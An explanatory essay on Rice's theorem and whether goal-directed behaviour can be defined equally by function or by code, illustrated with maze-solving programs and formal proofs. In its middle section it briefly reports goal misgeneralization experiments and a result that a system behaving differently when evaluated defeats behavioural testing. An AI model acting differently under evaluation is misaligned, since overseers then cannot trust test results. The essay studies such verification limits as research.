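# Rice's theorem and the definition of goal-directed behaviour

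## What does it mean to define goal-directed behaviour by function or by code?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can work out. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Roughly, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program behaves in a given way, such as squaring every number it receives or returning zero on at least one input. This is why nobody can write a perfect bug-checker. The theorem has also come up in a discussion among AI alignment researchers about what an agent is.

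Here, an agent is a system that pursues a goal. Viewed from the outside, its behaviour is goal-directed if its actions keep bringing about the same kind of outcome across many different situations. People also have a rough picture of how an agent works on the inside, in which it has a model of the world, considers possible actions, and picks the one it expects to lead to the goal. In 2019 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether an outside description and an inside description could ever apply to exactly the same programs, and Rice's theorem gives reason to doubt that they could.

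### Three programs for one maze task

Suppose a program receives a maze drawn as a square grid. Each square is either open or wall, and one open square is the start and another is the exit. The program must print a shortest list of moves from the start to the exit. If several lists are equally short, it must print the one that comes first alphabetically, and if no path exists, it must print "none". The rule about ties gives every maze exactly one right answer, which makes programs easy to compare.

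One program, the searcher, writes 0 on the exit, 1 on each open square next to the exit, 2 on each unnumbered open square next to a 1, and so on, until it has numbered the start or run out of reachable squares. Then it moves from the start, each time to a neighbouring square whose number is one lower. If several moves qualify, it takes the alphabetically first.

Another program is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for each possible input. (For a system that acts step by step, it stores an action for each possible sequence of observations.) This table covers mazes up to five squares by five and prints "none" for anything bigger. An n-by-n grid allows n²(n² − 1) choices of start and exit, and 2^(n² − 2) ways of placing walls on the remaining squares, so the five-by-five mazes alone take about five billion entries. Six-by-six mazes would need nearly 22 trillion more.

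The last program, the padded searcher, consists of the searcher's code plus a complete copy of the table in a routine that no instruction calls.

All three programs print the same answer on every maze up to five by five. The searcher and the padded searcher also agree on larger mazes, but the table gives the wrong answer for any six-by-six maze that has a path.

The *behaviour* of a program, or its *function*, is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the program computes, whatever its code looks like. Mathematicians treat a function as a set of ordered pairs, here pairs of a maze and an answer. Two functions are equal when they have the same pairs, and the explainer *Behavior versus structure* points out that this definition leaves out how the pairs are produced. Its smallest example is x + x and 2x, which are different calculations but the same function. Every computable function has infinitely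 many programs that compute it. The simplest way to see why is padding, which means adding code that doesn't change a program's output.

A *semantic property* is one that two programs with the same behaviour always share. "Prints a correct path for every maze that has one" is semantic. It is also *nontrivial*, meaning that some computable functions have it and others lack it. Running time and length are not semantic. The padded searcher, for example, computes the same function as the searcher but is billions of entries longer. A *syntactic specification* is a condition on the code itself, such as "contains a loop". For now, the term does not require that an algorithm be able to check the condition.

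*Structure* is harder to define. It means how a program is organised internally, which is not quite the same as its code. A post from an AI Safety Camp project, *when does external behaviour imply interal structure*, illustrates this with sorting programs. Quicksort and insertion sort behave identically but have different structures. Insertion sort can itself be written with nested loops or with recursion, and most programmers would call both versions insertion sort even though their code differs a good deal. The post suggests translating every sorting program into a stricter formal language that contains only one version of each method, but concedes that no algorithm may be able to do this.

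The padded searcher poses the same difficulty. It contains a table but never consults it, so most people would say that it has the structure of a searcher. Conversely, the table program could contain the searcher's routine without ever running it, and a scan for code that looks like search would count this program as a searcher. A definition of "searches" as a condition on code therefore has to deal with parts that never run.

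Good performance on an easy task also doesn't reveal a system's structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) considers mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. This rule is a *policy*, a mapping from what a system has observed so far to its next action, and it requires no map or plan. It enters dead ends, so its behaviour differs from the searcher's, but both have the semantic property of reaching the exit of every loop-free maze. In mazes with loops, the rule can lead a system around one block of wall forever.

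### Garrabrant's question

In short, the question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, or structure. Garrabrant offered one candidate architecture, a program that has a world model and a goal and searches over possible outputs until it finds one that, according to the model, leads to the goal. A *world model* is a part of a system from which one can predict the effects of actions on the environment. The searcher fits this description reasonably well, with the grid in memory as its world model, the exit as its goal and the numbering of squares as its search. The hope was for a theorem like the good regulator theorem, an older result that people often sum up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

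Garrabrant acknowledged that the question was not well specified, writing, "I don't know what 'agent-like behavior' or 'agent-like architecture' should mean." A world model might be anything that has high mutual information with the environment, meaning that its contents reveal a lot about the environment. The lookup table may also have a world model by that standard, because its five billion correct answers reveal a lot about mazes. Search is no easier to define. Garrabrant accepted that quite different architectures might count as agent-like and recommended choosing whichever definitions would make the theorem true, but mostly expected that no good choice exists.

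Whether a program searches can depend on how broadly we define "search". Another maze program turns the maze into a matrix A with a row and a column for each open square, and puts a 1 where two squares touch and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of Aᵏ for two squares equals the number of k-step walks between them. The program computes A, A², A³ and so on, and the first power with a nonzero entry for start and exit gives the length of the shortest path. (If there are m open squares and no power up to m − 1 has such an entry, no path exists.) The same powers give every other square's distance from the exit, and the program uses those distances to work out the moves. It behaves exactly like the searching program on every maze of every size, but it never tries out a path. We could define "search" broadly enough to include matrix multiplication, since the powers count all the walks at once. If we don't,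 a program can solve every maze perfectly without searching.

The theorem that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture can be made true by definition. Let S be the set of programs with agent-like architecture, wherever one draws its boundary, and call a behaviour agent-like if every program that computes it belongs to S. The implication then holds for any S. Garrabrant raised this definition and noted that it makes the theorem trivial, so the hard part is keeping the theorem from being empty.

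This definition has two problems. First, it can't be used to recognise agent-like behaviour, because applying it requires already knowing something about all of the infinitely many programs that compute a function. Second, it may not apply to any behaviour. If S contains only programs that number squares as the searcher does, the matrix program has the same behaviour but is outside S, so maze-solving is not agent-like. If every behaviour can be produced by some program outside S, no behaviour is agent-like, and the theorem is about an empty class. Widening S to contain every program makes every behaviour agent-like, so even a program that prints "none" for every maze counts as an agent.

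Hence a sharper version of the question. Is there a nonempty class of architectures, reasonably described as agent-like, that can be "equivalently specified either functionally or syntactically"? Written out in terms of programs, the question asks for a set C such that

- if a program is in C, every program with the same behaviour is in C;
- some condition on code picks out exactly the members of C.

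If the searcher is in C, the padded searcher and the matrix program must be too. Garrabrant's wording leaves it unclear whether an algorithm must be able to check the condition on code, and much depends on the answer.

Membership of C depends only on behaviour, so it is a semantic property. It is also nontrivial unless C contains programs for every computable function or for none. If it is nontrivial, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide membership for arbitrary code. Garrabrant wrote that the proposal looked as if it might conflict with the spirit of the theorem, and suggested two changes that might give it a chance. One is to make the claim probabilistic, so that agent-like behaviour makes agent-like architecture very likely instead of certain. The other is to let the claim include the program's *causal history*, meaning the process that produced it, such as design, training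 or evolution. For example, whoever filled in the maze table probably ran something like the searcher.

### Why people want an answer

Nobody can run a program on every input, so an observer has to guess what it does on the untested ones. *Behavior versus structure* gives this as the reason to care about a program's internal structure, since agent-like structure would carry over to other inputs, while agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not.

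An experiment with mazes shows how wrong the guess can be. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network by trial and error to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in varied mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and navigated competently to the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had required the same moves during training, so nobody could have told them apart from a record of the training runs. Scattering the cheese over a small region near the corner during training helped only somewhat, and the network kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

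Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often the cheese must be away from its usual corner during training for a network to learn to seek the cheese instead of the corner. The usual corner was the top left, and they varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under the standard training method, the networks kept heading for the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a variant where the rival target was a dish instead of a corner, 1% was enough. Both studies concern which goal fits a policy's behaviour. They don't determine its structure, since a network that heads for corners might do so by planning or by something more like the left-wall rule.

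*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem to the same effect for language models. If a system can behave differently when it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish between hypotheses about it that predict the same results on those tests but different behaviour elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is to study the system's internal mechanisms, as mechanistic interpretability attempts to do for neural networks. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a case close to the running example. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate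 grid mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the exit near their true positions but did worse on walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one.

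That looks like a slightly wrong world model guiding a search for the exit, but a probe shows only that information is present. Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at single layers and the moves did not change, so it remains unproved that this information causes the moves.

Another way to learn about a system's internal structure would be to prove a theorem that infers it from behaviour. Such a theorem has to establish structure, so Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, does not count results that show only equivalent behaviour. The research group Dovetail works on the *agent structure problem*, which asks whether, and under what conditions, agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, if the implication mostly holds, observing a system from outside can bound how agentic it is. If it fails,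 some systems can perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail regards such systems as less dangerous and worth knowing how to build. A formal criterion might also help locate an agent's world model and values within a larger system, a use discussed in *Defining agents*.

Some readers doubt that internal structure can be inferred from behaviour at all. A commenter on *when does external behaviour imply interal structure* describes a box with a red button and a wire that carries current while someone presses the button. The box may be a plain switch, or it may contain a radio that signals a nearby receiver, where another circuit does some computations and signals back to the box to close the circuit. An observer can't tell which from behaviour alone, and can conclude that the box is just a switch only by assuming that it is built in the simplest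 way.

The post's author largely agreed, but replied that an observer often has more to go on, such as the delay before the current flows, or a program's size and running time. In the post's example, a lookup table for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, so a short program that adds them correctly is not a table. But size and running time are not part of the function that a program computes, so this reply relies on more than behaviour in the strict sense.

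## What does Rice's theorem say, and how is it proved?

Rice's theorem is about behaviour in this strict sense, and an exact statement of it has to cover programs that never finish. The three maze programs halt on every maze, but other programs run forever on some or all of their inputs. When a program runs forever on an input, it gives no output, so the function it computes has a gap at that input. A *partial computable function* is any function that some program computes, with or without gaps. The searcher's function has no gaps. The *nowhere-defined function* has a gap at every input, and any program that runs forever on every input computes it. Two programs have the same behaviour if they halt on the same inputs and print the same output on each of those.

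Let P be a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm, given the code of an arbitrary program, always halts and correctly outputs whether the program computes a member of P.

A set P of this kind is called a nontrivial semantic property. For example, P could be the set of all functions that give the right answer on every maze. The programming language does not matter, as long as it can express any algorithm, as Python and C can.

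Textbooks often number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The *index set* of P contains the numbers of the programs that compute a member of P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states the theorem in these terms: every nontrivial index set is undecidable. The opening example in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) is the successor function, which adds 1 to a number. Even for a function this simple, no algorithm can separate all the programs that compute it from all those that don't.

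In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) stated the result for sets of numbers instead of functions. A set is *recursively enumerable* if some program can list its members. Rice showed that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell whether a set has the property from a program that lists the set. The version for functions covers this one, because the numbers a program lists are part of its behaviour.

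Part of the difficulty is that padding gives every partial computable function infinitely many programs, a fact known as the *padding lemma*. For example, we can make a program add m to some number and then subtract it again, for any m. So no finite list of maze-solving programs is complete, and an algorithm can't recognise maze-solvers just by looking them up. Such padding is easy to strip out, but it is much harder to deal with extra code whose effect depends on whether some other computation ever ends.

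### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to determine, from a program's code and an input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. It is semi-decidable because if the program does halt, running it will confirm this. But if the program is still running after a year, that alone doesn't show whether it will ever halt.

No algorithm decides the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument, which begins by supposing that some algorithm H does decide it. We could then write a program q that takes the code of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own code as input. If H outputs "yes", q loops forever, and if H outputs "no", q halts immediately.

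Now suppose q runs on its own code. If q halts, H must have output "no", meaning q doesn't halt. If q runs forever, H must have output "yes", meaning q halts. Both cases are contradictions, so H doesn't exist.

It follows that no algorithm can compute, for every program and input, a number of steps after which the program will never halt if it is still running. If one could, running the program for that many steps would show whether it ever halts.

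Hamkins and Nenu point out that the halting problem isn't in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, although many authors credit that paper with proving the problem undecidable. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The symbol question is equivalent to the halting problem, which is one reason Hamkins and Nenu find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

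### From halting to mazes

Suppose somebody claims to have an algorithm S that decides whether any given program solves every maze. S would also give us a way to decide the halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program T that does the following with any maze it receives:

1. run M on w and discard the output;
2. run the searcher on the maze and print its answer.

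M and w are fixed parts of T's code. If M halts on w, T gets to step 2 on every maze and solves them all, though perhaps slowly. If M runs forever on w, T never gets to step 2 and never prints anything. So T solves every maze if and only if M halts on w, and we could find out whether M halts on w by running S on T's code. Since no algorithm decides the halting problem, S doesn't exist.

Nobody has to run T for this, which is just as well, because T may never finish. The procedure only writes T's code, by pasting together M, w and the searcher, and then runs S on that code. (The *s-m-n theorem*, another standard result in computability theory, guarantees that an algorithm can build fixed inputs into a program in this way.)

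The maze argument also works for any set P that has at least one member but doesn't contain the nowhere-defined function. We replace the searcher in step 2 with a program that computes a member of P. T then computes that member if M halts on w, and the nowhere-defined function if M doesn't. An algorithm that decided P would therefore decide the halting problem.

If P contains the nowhere-defined function, step 2 must use a program that lacks the property. Such a program exists because P doesn't contain every function. For example, a program that never prints anything has the property of never printing a wrong answer to a maze. With the searcher in step 2, T has this property whether or not M halts, so we can't learn whether M halts by testing T for it. The lookup table lacks the property, because it prints "none" for six-by-six mazes that have a path. With the table in step 2, T prints a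 wrong answer if M halts on w, and prints nothing if M runs forever. An algorithm that decided whether programs ever print a wrong answer would again decide the halting problem.

The same adjustment works for every P that contains the nowhere-defined function. The complement of P, meaning all the partial computable functions outside P, doesn't contain that function, so the original argument shows that the complement is undecidable. Then P is undecidable too, because swapping "yes" and "no" in an algorithm for P would give an algorithm for its complement.

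The proof treats two cases, according to whether P contains the nowhere-defined function. Some logicians would object to this step because constructive logic does not allow such a split without a method for telling which case applies, and the proof provides none. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) avoids the split by using a pair of programs. It starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, which is Hilbert's tenth problem. For each equation, Brossard constructs two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first program then behaves like a program that has the property, and the second behaves like a program that lacks it.

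If a decider for the property existed, we could run it on both programs. If the equation has a solution, the decider outputs "yes" for one program and "no" for the other. If the equation has no solution, both programs search forever, so they have the same behaviour and the decider must give the same output for both. Comparing the outputs would therefore decide Hilbert's tenth problem. Brossard also checked the argument with the proof assistant Rocq.

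The same argument works for properties that don't involve polynomials. Suppose one copy of T has the searcher in step 2 and another has the table. For any property that the searcher has and the table lacks, a decider's outputs for the two copies would differ exactly when M halts on w.

Self-reference gives an even shorter proof. By a theorem of Kleene's, the second recursion theorem, we can write programs that have access to their own code. Given the supposed maze decider S, write a program that runs S on its own code, then behaves like the table if S outputs "yes" and like the searcher if S outputs "no". Whatever S outputs for this program is wrong. In *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, Kavvos (2017) studies this ability of programs to use their own code and derives an abstract version of Rice's theorem from it. The proof works because a program can contain any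 test that somebody proposes to apply to it. (Rice's own paper also extends the theorem to functions without gaps.)

### What running a program can confirm

Some undecidable properties, such as "prints a wrong answer to at least one maze", are still semi-decidable. An algorithm can run the program for one step on the first maze, then for two steps on each of the first two mazes, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. It can't finish each maze before starting the next, because the program may run forever on the first. It compares every answer with the searcher's, so if the program ever prints a wrong answer, the algorithm will find it.

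Rice described a general procedure of this kind. It uses a list, possibly infinite, of finite sets of numbers, which Rice called key sets. The procedure runs all programs in parallel and accepts a program as soon as the numbers it has listed include a whole key set. For functions, a key set is a finite collection of input-output pairs. In the maze example, each key set contains a single pair, a maze and a wrong answer to it. Rice conjectured that every semi-decidable property can be recognised this way, using some list of key sets.

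The conjecture was right and is now called the *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, also after Norman Shapiro, whose version dates from 1956. Call g a *finite part* of a function f if g is defined on only finitely many inputs and agrees with f on all of them. If a semantic property is semi-decidable, then a partial computable function has the property if and only if some finite part of it does. So when a function has the property, finitely many of its input-output pairs are enough to establish this, whatever the function does on other inputs.

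*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) gives the theorem in another form. An algorithm that must work for all programs can semi-decide exactly the same semantic properties whether it reads a program's code or only queries the function the program computes for its values. This is surprising, since the code fixes everything the program will ever do.

Rice's theorem now follows. If P were decidable, both P and its complement would be semi-decidable. One of them contains the nowhere-defined function, which has no pairs and is therefore a finite part of every function. That one must then contain every function, which leaves the other empty, so P is trivial. Rice's 1953 proof similarly used the set of all non-negative integers. Every nonempty semi-decidable class of sets must contain this set, so a nontrivial class and its complement can't both be semi-decidable.

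"Solves every maze" is harder to check than "prints a wrong answer", because neither the property nor its negation is semi-decidable. If the property were semi-decidable, some finite part of the searcher's function would have it, since the whole function does. But a finite part gives answers to only finitely many mazes, and there are infinitely many.

Suppose instead that the negation, "fails on at least one maze", were semi-decidable. Running forever counts as failing here, so the nowhere-defined function fails. That function is a finite part of the searcher's function, so the searcher would have to fail as well, but it doesn't.

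We can also show this without the Rice–Shapiro theorem. With the searcher in step 2, T fails on a maze if and only if M runs forever on w. An algorithm that could confirm every failure could therefore confirm every case in which M runs forever on w. We can confirm every case in which M halts on w by running M. Running M and the algorithm in parallel would therefore decide the halting problem.

To show that "solves every maze" itself is not semi-decidable, we need a different program, U. When U receives an n-by-n maze, it runs M on w for n steps. If M hasn't halted by then, U runs the searcher on the maze. If M has halted, U prints "none". If M halts after a million steps, U solves every maze smaller than a million squares by a million and prints "none" for the rest, as the lookup table does from six by six upwards. If M never halts, U solves every maze. Confirming that U solves every maze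 would therefore confirm that M never halts on w, and no algorithm can do that for every M and w where it is true.

U prints an answer to every maze, so any failure is a wrong answer that testing would eventually find. T is harder to test because it never prints a wrong answer, and a tester who gets no answer can't tell whether T has failed or just needs more time.

### Common misreadings

Rice's theorem leaves open the possibility of verifying a particular program. Rice followed the result with the remark, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For the searcher, a short proof by induction shows that the number on each square is the length of the shortest path from there to the exit. This is true of the exit, which gets 0. If it is true of all squares up to distance k, then the blank squares next to a k are exactly those at distance k + 1, and the searcher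 writes k + 1 on them. Every move it then prints leads to a square one step closer to the exit, so no list of moves is shorter. Because it takes the alphabetically first qualifying move each time, it also prints the alphabetically first of the shortest lists. If the numbers never reach the start, no path exists and "none" is correct.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, as Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. For any one fixed program, a correct algorithm exists, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" gives the right answer. An algorithm can also be right about many programs if it may output "don't know" for the rest. Alternatively, it can require programmers to supply a proof with their code, since checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical.

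But no single formal system can prove every case. If a system proves only true statements about programs, an algorithm can go through its proofs one by one and eventually find every program that the system can prove to be a maze-solver. If this included all maze-solvers, "solves every maze" would be semi-decidable, and it isn't. So there is a program that solves every maze but that the system can't prove to be a maze-solver. A stronger system may be able to prove it for that program, but will miss other maze-solvers.

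Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's code, such as its length, so it is also a misreading to say that every interesting property of programs is undecidable. An algorithm can check whether a program is longer than a thousand characters by counting them. Fox gives an example using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with a finite number of internal states. Having exactly n states is a nontrivial property of these machines, and an algorithm can easily check it.

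Fox uses the distinction to criticise Alfonseca and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. In Fox's view, a machine that takes absurdly long over simple tasks doesn't count as intelligent. If so, intelligence depends on a machine's running time as well as the function it computes, and Rice's theorem alone can't show that intelligence is undecidable.

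A property that the theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. One example is whether a program ever consults a table stored in its code. This isn't a semantic property, since the searcher could consult a table, ignore the result and still print the same answers. The padded searcher plainly never consults one. But we can write a program that runs M on w and then consults its table. It reaches the table if and only if M halts on w, so no algorithm can decide this property for all programs.

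Fox proves that a nontrivial semantic class remains undecidable even if we add finitely many other programs to it. For example, suppose we add the lookup-table program to the class of programs that solve every maze. The new class isn't semantic, because it leaves out other programs that behave just like the table. But if an algorithm could decide the new class, we could change it to output "no" for the table program, and it would then decide which programs solve every maze.

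An undecidable set can still be well defined, though people sometimes take "undecidable" to mean "ill-defined". Every program either solves every maze or fails on at least one, so the set of maze-solving programs is definite, even though no algorithm can decide membership for all programs. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the halting function, which equals 1 if a given program halts on a given input and 0 otherwise, as mathematically well-defined but not computable. Most sets of programs are undecidable, because there are more such sets than algorithms. Algorithms are finite pieces of text, so we could in principle arrange them all in one infinite list, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the sets of programs are too numerous for any such list.

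## Can one class of agents be specified both by behaviour and by code?

A set of programs can be well defined without being decidable, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle Garrabrant's question by itself. The answer depends on what "equivalently specified" means. If any condition on code counts, the answer is yes, but it is uninformative, because "this program, when run, solves every maze" is a condition on code that only restates the behaviour.

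We could ask for more in at least four ways:

1. The description of behaviour and the condition on code pick out the same programs, and an algorithm can always determine whether a program meets the condition.
2. They pick out the same programs, but the algorithm only has to confirm the programs that meet the condition, and may run forever on the rest.
3. They pick out the same functions. Every program that meets the condition behaves in the right way, and every behaviour of that kind has at least one program that meets the condition, though other programs with the same behaviour may not.
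4. The condition describes a structure that all programs with the behaviour must share, whether or not an algorithm can detect it.

### The same programs, with a test that always answers

Rice's theorem rules this out for every nontrivial class. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, explain the theorem by grouping programs so that two are in the same group exactly when they compute the same function. A semantic class consists of whole groups. By the theorem, any condition that an algorithm can check must accept every program, accept none, or split some group by accepting one program and rejecting another that behaves identically.

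For a condition such as "contains a search loop", we can see this without Rice's theorem. Any program, like the table program, could contain the searcher's routine without ever running it, so every group has a member that contains the loop. If the condition picked out whole groups, it would therefore include every program, but many programs contain no such loop.

Requiring the loop to run doesn't help, since a program can run it and ignore the result. This requirement also makes the condition harder to check, because no algorithm can find all the code that never runs. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) show this in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, even for programs that can only set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add one and test for equality.

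Rewriting a program causes the opposite error. The matrix program solves mazes without the searcher's loop. We could also store the searcher's code as data and run it through an interpreter, a program that reads instructions one at a time and carries them out. The interpreter's loop is the same whether the stored instructions search a maze or add numbers.

The self-referential proof of Rice's theorem also rules out a weaker test, which must be right about the clear cases but may give any answer on the rest. We might settle for such a test because "agent-like" is vague. Suppose the test has to accept every program that behaves like the searcher and reject every program that prints "none" for all mazes. A program can run the test on its own code, then print "none" for all mazes if the test accepts it and behave like the searcher if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong about a clear case.

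This is an instance of a theorem from a later paper by Moyen and Simonsen, which Baldan and colleagues extend. Under the theorem, a set of programs is undecidable if it contains every program for one function and no program for some other function. So no test of code can pick out exactly the agents if everyone agrees that one behaviour makes a program an agent and another does not, whether or not "agent" is vague in other cases.

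The theorem also limits cautious checkers, which always halt and accept only programs that solve every maze, but may reject some that do. Such a checker accepts no program that runs forever on every maze. If it accepted every program that computes some maze-solving function, the set of accepted programs would be undecidable, which is impossible because the checker decides it. So for every computable function, the checker rejects at least one program that computes it, which means that a rejection alone doesn't rule out any function.

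### Adding running time or structure

Kavvos describes a range of criteria for counting two programs as the same, from behaving alike to having the same code. Requiring them to behave alike and use similar resources falls in between. Having the same architecture presumably does too, so it matters how far Rice's theorem extends from behaviour towards code.

In *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008), Andrea Asperti considered sets of programs defined by both behaviour and the growth rate of running time, which is "intensional" because it depends on how a program computes its function. If a program belongs to such a set, so does every program that computes the same function and whose running time grows at the same rate. No nontrivial set of this kind is decidable.

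Baldan and colleagues give sorting as an example. Merge sort sorts n items in time proportional to n log n, and insertion sort takes time proportional to n². Suppose some test could recognise all programs that sort in time proportional to n log n. We could write a program that runs the test on its own code, then uses insertion sort if the test accepts it and merge sort if the test rejects it. The program's code never changes, so running the test adds the same number of steps to every input. This doesn't affect the growth rate, so the test is wrong about this program whether it accepts or rejects it.

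The same construction works for structure if we assume that a program which does some fixed computation and then runs the searcher still counts as having a searcher's structure, and likewise for the table. Given any proposed test for a searcher's structure, a program can run the test on its own code, then run the table if the test accepts it or the searcher if the test rejects it. The test is wrong in both cases, so an algorithm can't recognise a searcher's structure in arbitrary code, even if everybody agrees on what that structure is.

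This argument doesn't apply to a property so fine-grained that the preliminary computation changes it. Baldan and colleagues mention the property of halting after exactly n² + 2 steps, which their method can hardly handle, though they don't prove that it escapes every such theorem. But a definition of agency would be of little use if adding a few steps to a program could change whether it counts as an agent.

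### The same programs, with a test that only confirms

By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a test can confirm every member of a class, without having to reject non-members, only if finitely many of each member's input-output pairs guarantee its membership. Agents that solve at least a thousand mazes larger than 100 by 100 form such a class, but agents that solve every maze do not.

Every such class that contains the searcher also contains a lookup table. We can write a program that stores the finitely many answers that guarantee the searcher's membership and prints "none" for every other maze. This program gives those same answers, so it belongs to the class too. The same construction works for any other member. No class of this kind can therefore keep out lookup tables, which are the programs that a definition of agent-like architecture most needs to exclude.

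*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) examines how much more one can learn from a program than from an endless list of its function's values. Code gives no advantage if programs may run forever. If all the programs always halt, code still gives no advantage for deciding semantic properties, but it can help confirm them, as Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 with a specially constructed property.

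Hoyrup and Rojas proved that the extra information amounts to an upper bound on the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The length of any program for the function is such a bound.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* gives a simple argument for why a bound on program length helps in languages where every program halts. If we know that some program of at most a thousand characters computes a function, we have only finitely many candidates. We can discard each candidate that disagrees with a value of the function, while running the confirming algorithm on the code of all of them. If we eventually discard or confirm every candidate, the function has the property, because we never discard a program that computes it and so must have confirmed one.

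If every program halts, a function can have a confirmable property even when no finite part of the function is enough to confirm it, so the argument that turned each member into a table no longer works. But somebody has to guarantee that the programs halt, for example by restricting the language.

### The same functions, from a restricted language

LOOP is a small programming language whose variables hold non-negative whole numbers. A program can set a variable to zero, copy it, or raise or lower it by one. It can also repeat a block of instructions x times, where x is a variable's value when the repetition begins. Because x is fixed from then on, every LOOP program halts.

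The functions that LOOP programs compute are the *primitive recursive functions*. They include nearly every function people compute in practice. The maze searcher's function is one of them, because the numbering takes at most as many rounds as the maze has squares. But some computable functions without gaps are not primitive recursive. A standard example is the Ackermann function, which has a simple definition but grows extremely fast.

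An algorithm can easily check whether a text is a LOOP program, so we have a class of functions and a checkable condition on code that match in the third sense. A Python program for addition behaves like a LOOP program without being one, but the match only requires that each function have at least one LOOP program.

Other languages can express exactly the functions computable in *polynomial time*, meaning that some program computes them in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Computing such a function is a semantic property of a program, although the program's own running time is not. A slow program has the property if any fast program computes the same function.

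Alan Cobham found the first such language in the 1960s. Cook (1967), in *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions*, already compared Cobham's class with one that corresponds to nondeterministic polynomial time and conjectured that the second is larger, an early relative of the P versus NP problem. The definition in *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation* (2018) starts with a few simple functions and allows two ways of building more. One is to feed the output of one function into another. The other is recursion on a number's binary digits:

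- f(0, y) = g(y);
- f(2x, y) = h₀(x, y, f(x, y)) for x above 0;
- f(2x + 1, y) = h₁(x, y, f(x, y)).

Each step removes one binary digit, so a number with n digits takes n steps. A loop that counted down from the number could take nearly 2ⁿ steps.

Keeping the number of steps small isn't enough, because the intermediate results can grow too quickly. Let d(0) = 1, and let d(2x) and d(2x + 1) both be d(x) written twice in a row. An input of 30 digits then gives an output of 2³⁰ digits, over a billion. Cobham therefore required that f never exceed some function already in the class. The number of digits in x # y, one of the starting functions, is about the length of x times the length of y. This allows the output's length to grow polynomially, but no function in the class is large enough to bound d.

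Cobham's condition depends on more than the form of the code, because somebody has to prove the bound. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook removed this requirement in 1992. They divided each function's inputs into "normal" and "safe". Recursion can run only along the digits of a normal input, and the result of a recursive call can be used only as a safe input. *Cyclic Implicit Complexity* (2021) calls this *safe recursion*. It rules out d, which writes two copies of d(x), the result of a recursive call, one after the other. Writing one number after another requires recursion along the digits of one of them, and here both are safe inputs.

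According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), Cobham controls growth with explicit bounds, while Bellantoni and Cook control the flow of information. Both approaches yield the polynomial-time functions. *A Formalization of Polytime Functions* (2011) translates programs between the two languages in both directions. It also proves that the length of an output in Bellantoni and Cook's language is at most the length of the longest safe input plus a polynomial in the lengths of the normal inputs.

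Rice's theorem fails in such languages. We can decide whether a LOOP program solves a particular maze by running it, since it always halts. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* gives a less obvious decidable property, based on how regular a function is. We number all LOOP programs and all mazes, and choose a limit h(n) that rises slowly with n and eventually passes every number. A function has the property if, for each n, some program numbered h(n) or lower gives the same answers as the function on the first n mazes.

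No finite number of answers can confirm this property, because later answers might become irregular. But an algorithm can decide it from the function's code. If that code is program number 5,000, the condition holds automatically once h(n) reaches 5,000, so the algorithm has only finitely many values of n to check.

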